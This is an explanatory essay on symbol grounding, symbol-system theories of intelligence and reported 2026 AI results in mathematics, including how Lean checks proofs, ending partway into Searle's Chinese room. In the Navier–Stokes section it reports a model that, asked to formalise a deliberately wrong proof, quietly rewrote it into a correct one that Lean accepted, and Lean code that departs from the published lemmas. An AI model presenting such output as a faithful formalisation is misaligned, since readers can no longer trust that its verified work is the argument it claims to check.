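# Symbol grounding, and whether skill at symbolic reasoning shows general cognition or agency

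## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a system can mean something to that system, and not only to the people who read them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set it out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) for computers that manipulate symbols by rule. It is usually discussed with a second question, whether great skill at symbolic reasoning shows that a system can handle problems in general, or that it is an agent. Symbolic reasoning means drawing conclusions by operating on symbols, as in algebra, logic, programming and mathematical proof.

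For decades the examples in this debate were toy programs, but they now include AI systems that attempt research mathematics. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November a mathematician at its rival Anthropic claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof had not been independently confirmed when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) appeared. People already connect such results with general intelligence. A mathematician at Monash University, writing in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* (2026), suspects that excitement over artificial general intelligence was one motive for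 OpenAI's release.

So suppose a machine that outdoes every human at mathematics, and suppose its owners then connect it to cameras, microphones and a robot arm. Is it intelligent? The question is too coarse to answer. It runs together at least four verdicts, and each can hold where the others fail:

- It thinks. Someone half asleep who turns a nonsense formula over and over is thinking, though the formula means nothing, the sleeper could not manage a task just then, and nothing gets done.
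- Its symbols mean something to it. A tomato sorter whose label "ripe" depends on what its own camera picks up has, on a modest account of meaning, one meaningful symbol. It has no thoughts, no other skills and no goals.
- It has general cognition, the ability to handle a broad range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. A system that coped with any question on any subject would qualify, even if it did so by unthinking computation over signs that meant nothing to it, and sat idle between questions.
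- It is an agent. A bacterium that swims towards sugar acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something, on a thin definition of agency, with no thought, no symbols and hardly any range.

Each example depends on a definition, the sorter example most of all, because anyone who holds that only a mind can mean something will reject it. The new camera and arm also affect different verdicts. The camera plausibly matters to what the machine's symbols mean, and the arm to whether it acts, but neither changes what the machine's earlier theorems were evidence of.

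### Turing's two routes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He hoped that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and ended the paper by asking where to start. Many people, he wrote, favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both approaches should be tried.

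His other remarks suggest that he did not think senses were essential. He estimated the brain's storage capacity at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the lower values, and guessed that most of it was used for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily required more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man". He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He was not troubled that it would lack legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Her example is weaker support for educating a machine with no senses at all, since her teacher reached her through touch.

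Engineers eventually followed neither route. Language models learned English, the aim of the route through the senses, but they learned it from text, without anyone pointing at things, and then went on to mathematics. The machine in the case gets its sense organs last. Harnad had already responded to the idea that adding them last is harmless. He wrote that many defenders of symbolic AI took cognition to be a self-contained module that needs only the right peripheral devices to "see" the objects its symbols refer to. He thought they badly underestimated how much work it takes to pick those objects out.

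### What a symbol system is

A symbol system is a set of tokens manipulated by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and that can be given a systematic interpretation. Three lines are enough to show one at work:

```
1.  p → q
2.  q → r
3.  p → r
```

The third line follows from the other two by a rule: when the sign after one arrow matches the sign before another, write a new line with the two outer signs and an arrow between them. Someone who had never heard of logic could apply this rule, and so could a very short program, because it refers only to shapes and positions.

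If the letters mean "n is divisible by 8", "n is divisible by 4" and "n is divisible by 2", and the arrow means "if … then", the third line is a truth of arithmetic. If the letters instead stand for three people in order of height, and the arrow means "is shorter than", the same line is a fact about Ann and Carol. The letters can stand for anything of the right kind and the step stays valid, but the arrow's meaning is more restricted. If it means "is a parent of", the rule leads from true lines to a false one, because a parent's parent is a grandparent. In the definition, "systematic" means that an interpretation has to fit every move the system can make.

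Harnad's definition of a symbol system has eight parts. The most important one here is that the rules must be explicit, which means they must themselves be written in tokens. A thermostat behaves as though it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule isn't written anywhere in the thermostat, so it is not a symbol system.

Rules of this kind determine which steps are allowed, but not which one to take. Turing observed that a reasoner has a very large number of allowed moves at each stage, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both may be sound. Superhuman skill at mathematics is mostly the ability to make these choices better than humans do.

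### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, turned the symbol system into a theory of intelligence in the lecture they gave on receiving computing's Turing Award. Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions built out of symbols, which are physical patterns, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their hypothesis reads:

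> A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

This combines two claims. The necessity claim is that any system that shows general intelligence is, on analysis, a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that any physical symbol system of sufficient size "can be organized further" to show general intelligence. The machine in the case challenges the sufficiency claim, which reflects the hope that enough skill with symbols will bring the rest of general intelligence.

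The hypothesis as worded is weaker than that hope. "Can be organized further" allows for a symbol system that is superb at proofs and poor at everything else, which someone would still have to organise into a general intelligence. By "general intelligent action", Newell and Simon meant behaviour with the scope of human action: in any real situation, appropriate to the system's ends and adapted to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Because this definition includes both range and ends, the hypothesis ties general cognition and agency together. Anyone judging the mathematical machine has to assess them separately.

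Newell and Simon gave a minimal but precise definition of meaning. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Their model was list processing, a 1956 programming technique in which a symbol holds the memory address of another list. When colleagues repeatedly asked where the data were, they answered that there were none, only symbols that designated other symbol structures. These links meet their definition of designation, but they connect one part of a computer's memory to another, which is roughly where Harnad's objection begins.

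Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was that chess programs had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years, and that other programs could handle puzzles, scheduling and visual scenes. Their evidence for necessity was that programs modelled on people thinking aloud reproduced some of the steps people took, and that no rival theory was equally specific. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell still called the idea the most fundamental contribution AI and computer science had made to cognitive science so far, but he noted that it remained a hypothesis that symbols in this sense include the ones humans use every day.

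### How a language model differs

The rival approach came later, and it is the technology behind the mathematics of 2026. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by weighted links, which engineers train to predict text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The text is split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols. The network predicts the next token, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to write out its reasoning step by step.

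A language model converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Nobody writes down its rules of inference, and whatever plays their role is in the learned weights. For this reason Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, denies that language models are symbolic systems in the classical sense, and adds that the old worry about meaningless symbols returns as a worry about meaningless vectors. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast with SOAR, a program that models human cognition by storing and manipulating explicit symbols. Yet it also notes that even GPT-3, an early language model, could solve school mathematics problems by writing out tokens that looked like a person's working.

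If a language model is not a symbol system but becomes generally intelligent, the hypothesis's necessity claim is false and its sufficiency claim remains untested. The remaining question about sufficiency is then whether mastery of symbolic reasoning, by whatever mechanism, brings general intelligent action with it or is at least good evidence for it.

The "if" is in real doubt, though. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a puzzle about order. Suppose that a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], and encodes the sentence by adding them, which gives [2.6, 1.5]. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out identical. An older proposal by Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, avoids this by multiplying the vector for each word with a vector for its role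 before summing. Take cats as (1, 0), dogs as (0, 1), subject as (1, 0) and object as (0, 1), and leave the verb aside. With one row per animal and one column per role, the two sentences become different grids:

$$\text{cats chase dogs}: \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats}: \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this type to the internal vectors of trained networks. When they replaced the real vectors with the formula's output, the networks behaved much as before. This result held for language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Editing the vectors also had the predicted effect. When the researchers moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside the representation, the model continued as though the text had described a clever lawyer.

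That is serious evidence against Harnad's 1990 claim that networks are not symbolic because their states do not decompose and recombine systematically. It doesn't show that they are symbol systems in his full sense, because his definition also requires explicit rules, and symbolic structure in the data is not the same as a symbolic rule. The seven language models were also fairly small, and none was among the systems whose mathematical results made the news.

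Griffiths and colleagues instead argue that neural networks greatly weaken both the case that human minds run on symbols and Newell and Simon's case that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. The best evidence for symbols in the mind used to be that people can combine familiar parts in new ways and produce sentences with new structures, and networks can now do both. But Griffiths and colleagues also caution that the networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, and that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can still alter what a model does.

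Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further. In The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* (2025), he argues that symbols are tools a reasoner learns to use, as people learn algebra, and not what intelligence is made of. The article was prompted by the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level using ordinary language. DeepMind's silver-medal result a year earlier had relied on a formal language. The change fits Lampinen's view but doesn't settle the question, because a model that writes English may still contain something like the grids above.

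### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a proof written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The three-line derivation looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun h => h2 (h1 h)
```

Everything before `:=` states that if p → q and q → r, then p → r. The second line is the proof. It takes any proof of p, uses `h1` to turn it into a proof of q, and uses `h2` to turn that into a proof of r. Lean accepts the file because `h1` and `h2` are each applied to the kind of proof they require, and would reject it if they changed places.

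Lean is a symbol system in the strict sense, which makes it useful to pair with a language model. The model can propose thousands of bad arguments, and the checker will reject them. But the checker cannot confirm that the statement being proved is the problem people cared about, according to Hindustan Times. If someone meant to prove r but typed p → r, the file would pass and r would remain unproved. A pass also doesn't show how the model found the proof, or whether p meant anything to it.

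### The order of judgement

A judge should check the machine's mathematics first, because nothing follows from a proof that is wrong or that proves something else. The judge should then consider what would count as thinking, including whether something that has never sensed anything could think at all. The third topic is meaning, where the judge needs to know how much a system can learn about the world from text alone before deciding what the cameras and the arm add. The fourth is general ability, starting with people, because the habit of treating mathematical talent as a sign of wider intelligence came from observing them. Testing whether that habit is reliable for machines requires evidence from machines. Agency can come last because it depends a good deal on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns, and an engineer can change the harness without changing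 the mathematics.

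## How good machine mathematics is, and how a claim of it is checked

### From school competitions to open problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. They wrote their solutions in prose, so people had to mark them. According to the Lean project's timeline, the company Harmonic also reached gold that month with a system called Aristotle, which wrote its solutions in Lean, so a program could mark them.

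FrontierMath is a harder test that the research institute Epoch AI built from problems by professional mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can check the model's. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between.

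By then attention had moved to unsolved problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which most mathematicians had believed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes both results and counts solutions to famous problems by year, with help from Wikipedia and Claude. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI, and thirteen claimed in 2026, all with AI. Not all thirteen are settled mathematics, since three were not yet on Wikipedia's list and one is a candidate theory in physics.

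Forecasters had not expected this pace. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians had solved one of these famous problems before 2026. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

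### Claimed, checked and accepted

"Solved" can mean that someone has announced a proof, that a program has checked it, or that the mathematicians competent to judge it have accepted it. OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists has reached only the first stage. The company has given all 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has reached the second stage. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran most of the formal checks within two days.

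To award its $1 million prize for a Millennium problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No result from this autumn can qualify before autumn 2028. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the prize for its result.

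| Result | Announced in 2026 | Standing at the end of November | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Formally checked by OpenAI; the code is public | OpenAI |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Just under half have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three within a day | Retraction Watch, Pagel |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Claimed; the model's output is public | Hindustan Times |
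| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Claimed; the model's output is public | Hindustan Times |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Claimed; the proof is withheld | Hindustan Times |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Formally checked by outsiders | Maier |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Claimed | Pagel |
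| The matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 (OpenAI) | 24 November | Claimed | Pagel |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's result is that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it and finite energy throughout, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain basic problem.

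The Kakeya conjecture gives the best comparison with human work. It concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving the standard three-dimensional case with Joshua Zahl, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes. If OpenAI's October claim is right, its model has extended that result to every dimension.

### Who or what did the marking

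Comparing a model's final answer with the known one is the easiest check, but also the weakest. A model can reach the right number by a bad argument or a guess, and the FrontierMath corrections show that a test can contain errors. Human readers can follow a whole argument, but they are slow and cannot referee hundreds of machine-written papers at once.

Formal checking avoids both problems. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

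The Riemann proof tested this method harder than any earlier proof. Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. According to Maier, the volunteers first confirmed that everything compiled. They then checked that the files did not contain the keyword `sorry`, which lets an author leave a gap in a proof and still compile the file. They also found no new axioms, which could have let the author assume what he had to prove. Four more kernels accepted the proof, and two of them come with a formal argument that they cannot accept a false one. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

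On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. A few of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, including one that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading expert on Lean, was waiting for. The evidence is still strong by any ordinary standard, because several independently written programs would all have to miss an error.

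### Whether the theorem is the right one

Because a checker can pass the wrong theorem, someone has to compare the theorem in the file with the one in the headline. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done most of this work before any proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge's final theorem uses Mathlib's definition. In ordinary notation it comes to this:

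$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots \ \text{ and } \ s\neq 1,\quad \text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The points −2, −4 and so on are the trivial zeros, and at s = 1 the function has no finite value. Volunteers read the definitions by hand, and two programs confirmed that the proof ends in Mathlib's statement, not an altered copy. So nobody needs to read the 17 million lines to trust the result, as long as people have read the short statement and the definitions behind it. If Alpöge had supplied his own definition of the zeta function, an error in it could have made the theorem easy or meaningless without any checker detecting it.

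Headlines often overstate the theorem. Many reports credit Alpöge with proving the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but his further theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, and people also use that name for the hypothesis about other families. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result depends on an outside force. The official problem allows one in a disproof, so the result answers it, but a reader may assume that the fluid breaks down without one, which is what Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed in November. A solution to the Yang–Mills prize problem must prove a "mass gap" as well as existence.

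### A worked case: the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper in English and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the English paper could still be wrong even if the formal statement is right and Lean accepts the code.

They first tried a small example with a deliberately bad proof. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The bad proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factors instead, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

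This is because a model that turns a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until the checker accepts it, and the checker compares the code only with the theorem, not with the English proof. If the English proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to finish.

Bastounis and colleagues then found departures in the Navier–Stokes proof itself. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. It looks for the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F, written N⁻¹F, and limits how large that function and its derivatives can be. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The two versions are:

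$$\text{paper: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean: }\ \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5}$$

In the paper, control of four extra derivatives of F is enough. The Lean version requires five, so it assumes more and proves less.

Both arguments split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the answer costs m more such factors. Each derivative of F that is under control wins one factor back. With m + 4 of them, the bound on each wave is a constant times

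$$(1+|k|)^{m}\cdot(1+|k|)\cdot(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}=(1+|k|)^{-3}$$

The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³, or 1/r², which is finite. The paper's step therefore looks sound, but Lean has not checked it. The Lean code proves a weaker statement, using one more derivative to get a fourth power, whose total is also finite.

The other mismatch is more fundamental. To prove that two solutions must be the same, the paper controls a term involving pressure with a bound that depends only on the local size of the difference between the two velocities. In the Lean version, the bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, and neither bound easily yields the other.

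None of this makes the theorem doubtful. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the English proof is correct, and Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That may well be true, but it would confirm the mismatch, because Lean would have checked a different proof from the one mathematicians are reading. The mismatch can largely be ignored when judging whether the system solved the problem, but anyone who wants to build on Lemma 8.6 needs ordinary peer review of the paper.

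Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can do in every case. This claim is about the worst cases, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to compare a particular paper with its code. When they directed GPT-6 Astra to Lemma 8.6, it described the discrepancy in under four minutes, although confirming such discrepancies by hand was slow and delicate.

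### Steering, computing power and training data

A proof is evidence about the whole process that produced it, including the people involved. OpenAI gives a fairly full account of that process for Navier–Stokes. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups of agents (copies of the model with tools and a shared message channel) the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof that fluids stay smooth, and gave other groups the versions that ask for a disproof. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the researchers moved agents over to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the groups' best ideas. By this account people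 supplied no mathematical ideas, but they chose the target and decided when to concentrate agents on it.

The search was also very large. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer after 88 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, roughly the text of a million books, and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). So the claim that this system is better than any mathematician compares one person with thousands of agents run at great expense. The system's ability is still real, but a single conversation with the same model would not display it.

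GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. In 2025, a person needed days or even weeks to formalise a one-page textbook proof, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum for its article *Beweisprüfer und KI*.

Alpöge's role in the Riemann proof was larger and is harder to separate from Claude's. He is a specialist who had wanted to solve the problem since his student days, and he steered Claude for about six weeks. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, which involved a chain of constructions called theta lifts. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His announcement did not name the version of Claude, so outsiders could not easily test how a less expert partner would have done with it.

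Training data is another difficulty, because it could have contained useful unpublished work, though not the accepted answer to an open problem. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for nearly a year on problems close to Navier–Stokes, using both Codex and Claude. He told OpenAI that the pair's Codex sessions held drafts and asked whether it had trained the model on them. By his account in The Pioneer, he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It adds that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result needs no outside force while theirs does. No outsider can settle this without access to the training data. The rumour may also have helped,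 since OpenAI learned from it that such problems were within reach.

It is also unclear how new the ideas are. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the proof combined many things that people "had toyed with" but never put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis worked quite differently.

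### Solving, posing and explaining

The best systems can now fairly be called superhuman at solving problems that someone has already posed, provided that they run at this scale and that mathematicians choose the targets. Programs have verified proofs of two statements that specialists had failed to settle for about 90 and 167 years. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which became public hours after Alpöge's announcement. He called it incomplete, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, mentions gaps in its logic. If others can fill them, the claim of superhuman skill may need qualifying, because one person came close to a proof at about the same time.

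The evidence about posing good problems is much thinner. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics behind fast MRI scans. It began when researchers asked whether they could rebuild an image from far fewer samples than everyone thought necessary. He believes current models would not have known to ask this, though he offers no test of that belief. An episode from August 2026 is weak evidence to the contrary. Staff at Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had found a question worth answering, though it was close to the one a person had given it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve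 math’s hardest problem* described the result as significant progress on a related problem but no progress on the hypothesis itself.

Mathematicians complain most about how poorly the results are explained. Nobody can explain the whole Riemann proof, including Alpöge, who says he has not mastered large parts of it. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages, and chose not to publish it. Pagel calls most of OpenAI's results unintelligible to humans. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised the labs for impenetrable papers and secrecy, and Buzzard said the labs were doing only one part of the job.

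Mathematicians had relied on proof-checking software for hard proofs before. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked users of one such program, Lean, to check a proof because he could find nobody else expert enough, and they confirmed it half a year later. But Scholze understood his argument and could teach it to others.

A correct proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a proof of it would make all of them unconditional. So Manderscheid goes too far when he argues that mathematics loses its value if nobody knows why it is true, because nobody can then apply it. He is more convincing when he says that understanding lets people carry a method into new areas. Tao calls the work of absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context "digestion", and wants mathematicians to value it more.

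Undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology organised a "Mathathon", sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which teams using AI would attack open problems. About two thousand mathematicians signed an open letter against it because they feared a flood of poor papers and companies taking credit for students' work. Quanta Magazine reports that the organisers talked to their critics and changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic's ended by mutual agreement with the organisers.

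The labs have answered these complaints only in part. OpenAI wrote that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on its models' progress, which is a different aim from teaching mathematicians something. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI has its committee. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and talks, and expects others to simplify the argument greatly. That may already have begun. Datta reports that one team, unnamed in the article, cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000 and found the proof correct.

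## What would count as thinking

Two people can agree that the Riemann proof is correct, and on every fact about how Alpöge and Claude produced it, but use different criteria for thinking and so disagree about whether Claude was doing it. Most of what people say about whether machines think relies on four criteria: the system's behaviour, its causal powers, the organisation of its inner states, and whether one can predict it by attributing beliefs to it. These criteria lead to different conclusions about the mathematical machine, so the choice of criterion largely determines the answer.

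In *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers treats the ability to judge that something is true as the minimum for thinking. A machine thinks that 7 is prime only if it judges that 7 is prime, and the four criteria differ in what they require for this judgment beyond printing the sentence "7 is prime."

### Four criteria

Turing judged thinking by behaviour, so a machine that passes for a person in his imitation game deserves the credit a person would get. He defended this against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that on this view the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people extend to one another the "polite convention that everyone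 thinks", and go by what others say and do. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do in its sonnet in place of "a summer's day", and the machine answering that it wouldn't scan. He doubted that anyone would call a machine a parrot if it could keep this up. He did find consciousness mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine can think. *Doing and Feeling*, Harnad's dialogue with Claude, quotes his passage on the mystery.

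Skill at proofs does little to help a machine pass Turing's test. Turing expected interrogators to set arithmetic problems and a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes, because its accuracy would give it away. A machine good at mathematics would therefore have to hide the skill that made people wonder whether it could think. Failing would prove little, since Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person. Passing is stronger evidence, which Chalmers describes as a case for thinking that stands until someone defeats it.

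In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He held that brains produce understanding through their chemistry and physical structure, as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. The machine would not need neurons, and he allowed that Martians might understand with brains made of different stuff. His best argument is that a simulation lacks the effects of the thing it simulates. A simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. This argument is not decisive, because simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated addition is an addition, and a proof is a proof whatever produced it. To apply the argument to thinking, one must already know whether thinking is more like rain or more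 like adding. The criterion is also hard to apply to an unfamiliar machine, because Searle left it to future science to find out which physical processes have the right powers.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares this to being a doorstop, which depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. On this view, a belief that it is raining is any state that seeing rain tends to produce and that tends to make someone who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. The best argument for the view is a thought experiment about a patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial part that responds to every signal as the neuron did. Otto's behaviour never changes, and there is no obvious step at which he would stop thinking.

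Ned Block objected by imagining the population of China phoning one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons firing. If organisation is enough, the country would have pains and thoughts that no citizen has, which many people find absurd. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers* (2025), Peter Godfrey-Smith attacks a different argument for functionalism, in which Chalmers uses perfect simulations of people to argue that the material of a mind doesn't matter. The example of Otto's surgeons depends on a similar premise, that an artificial part could do everything a neuron does. A judge who uses this criterion has to look inside the machine, since two machines could print the same proof and work quite differently. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside a language model, and the model continued the text as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is the right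 kind of evidence, though it concerns only one effect of one state.

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict enough of its varied behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover. He called treating a system this way taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, doesn't work out what its circuits will do. The player assumes that it wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed the undefended bishop, and so expects it to take the bishop. In the criterion's favour, this is how people recognise believers every day, and someone who could predict every move from physics alone would still miss a real pattern. But the criterion seems to count too many things as believers. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy as writing that even thermostats can be said to have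 beliefs, and replies that any theory with this consequence is false. Dennett answered that belief comes in degrees. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict as easily from its wiring, whereas a chess player's opponent can hardly do without such talk.

### The Chinese room

Searle aimed his best-known argument at what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat the hamburger? The program could answer no, although the story never says so, because it held general information about restaurants. Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself:

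1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not tell it from meaningless squiggles.
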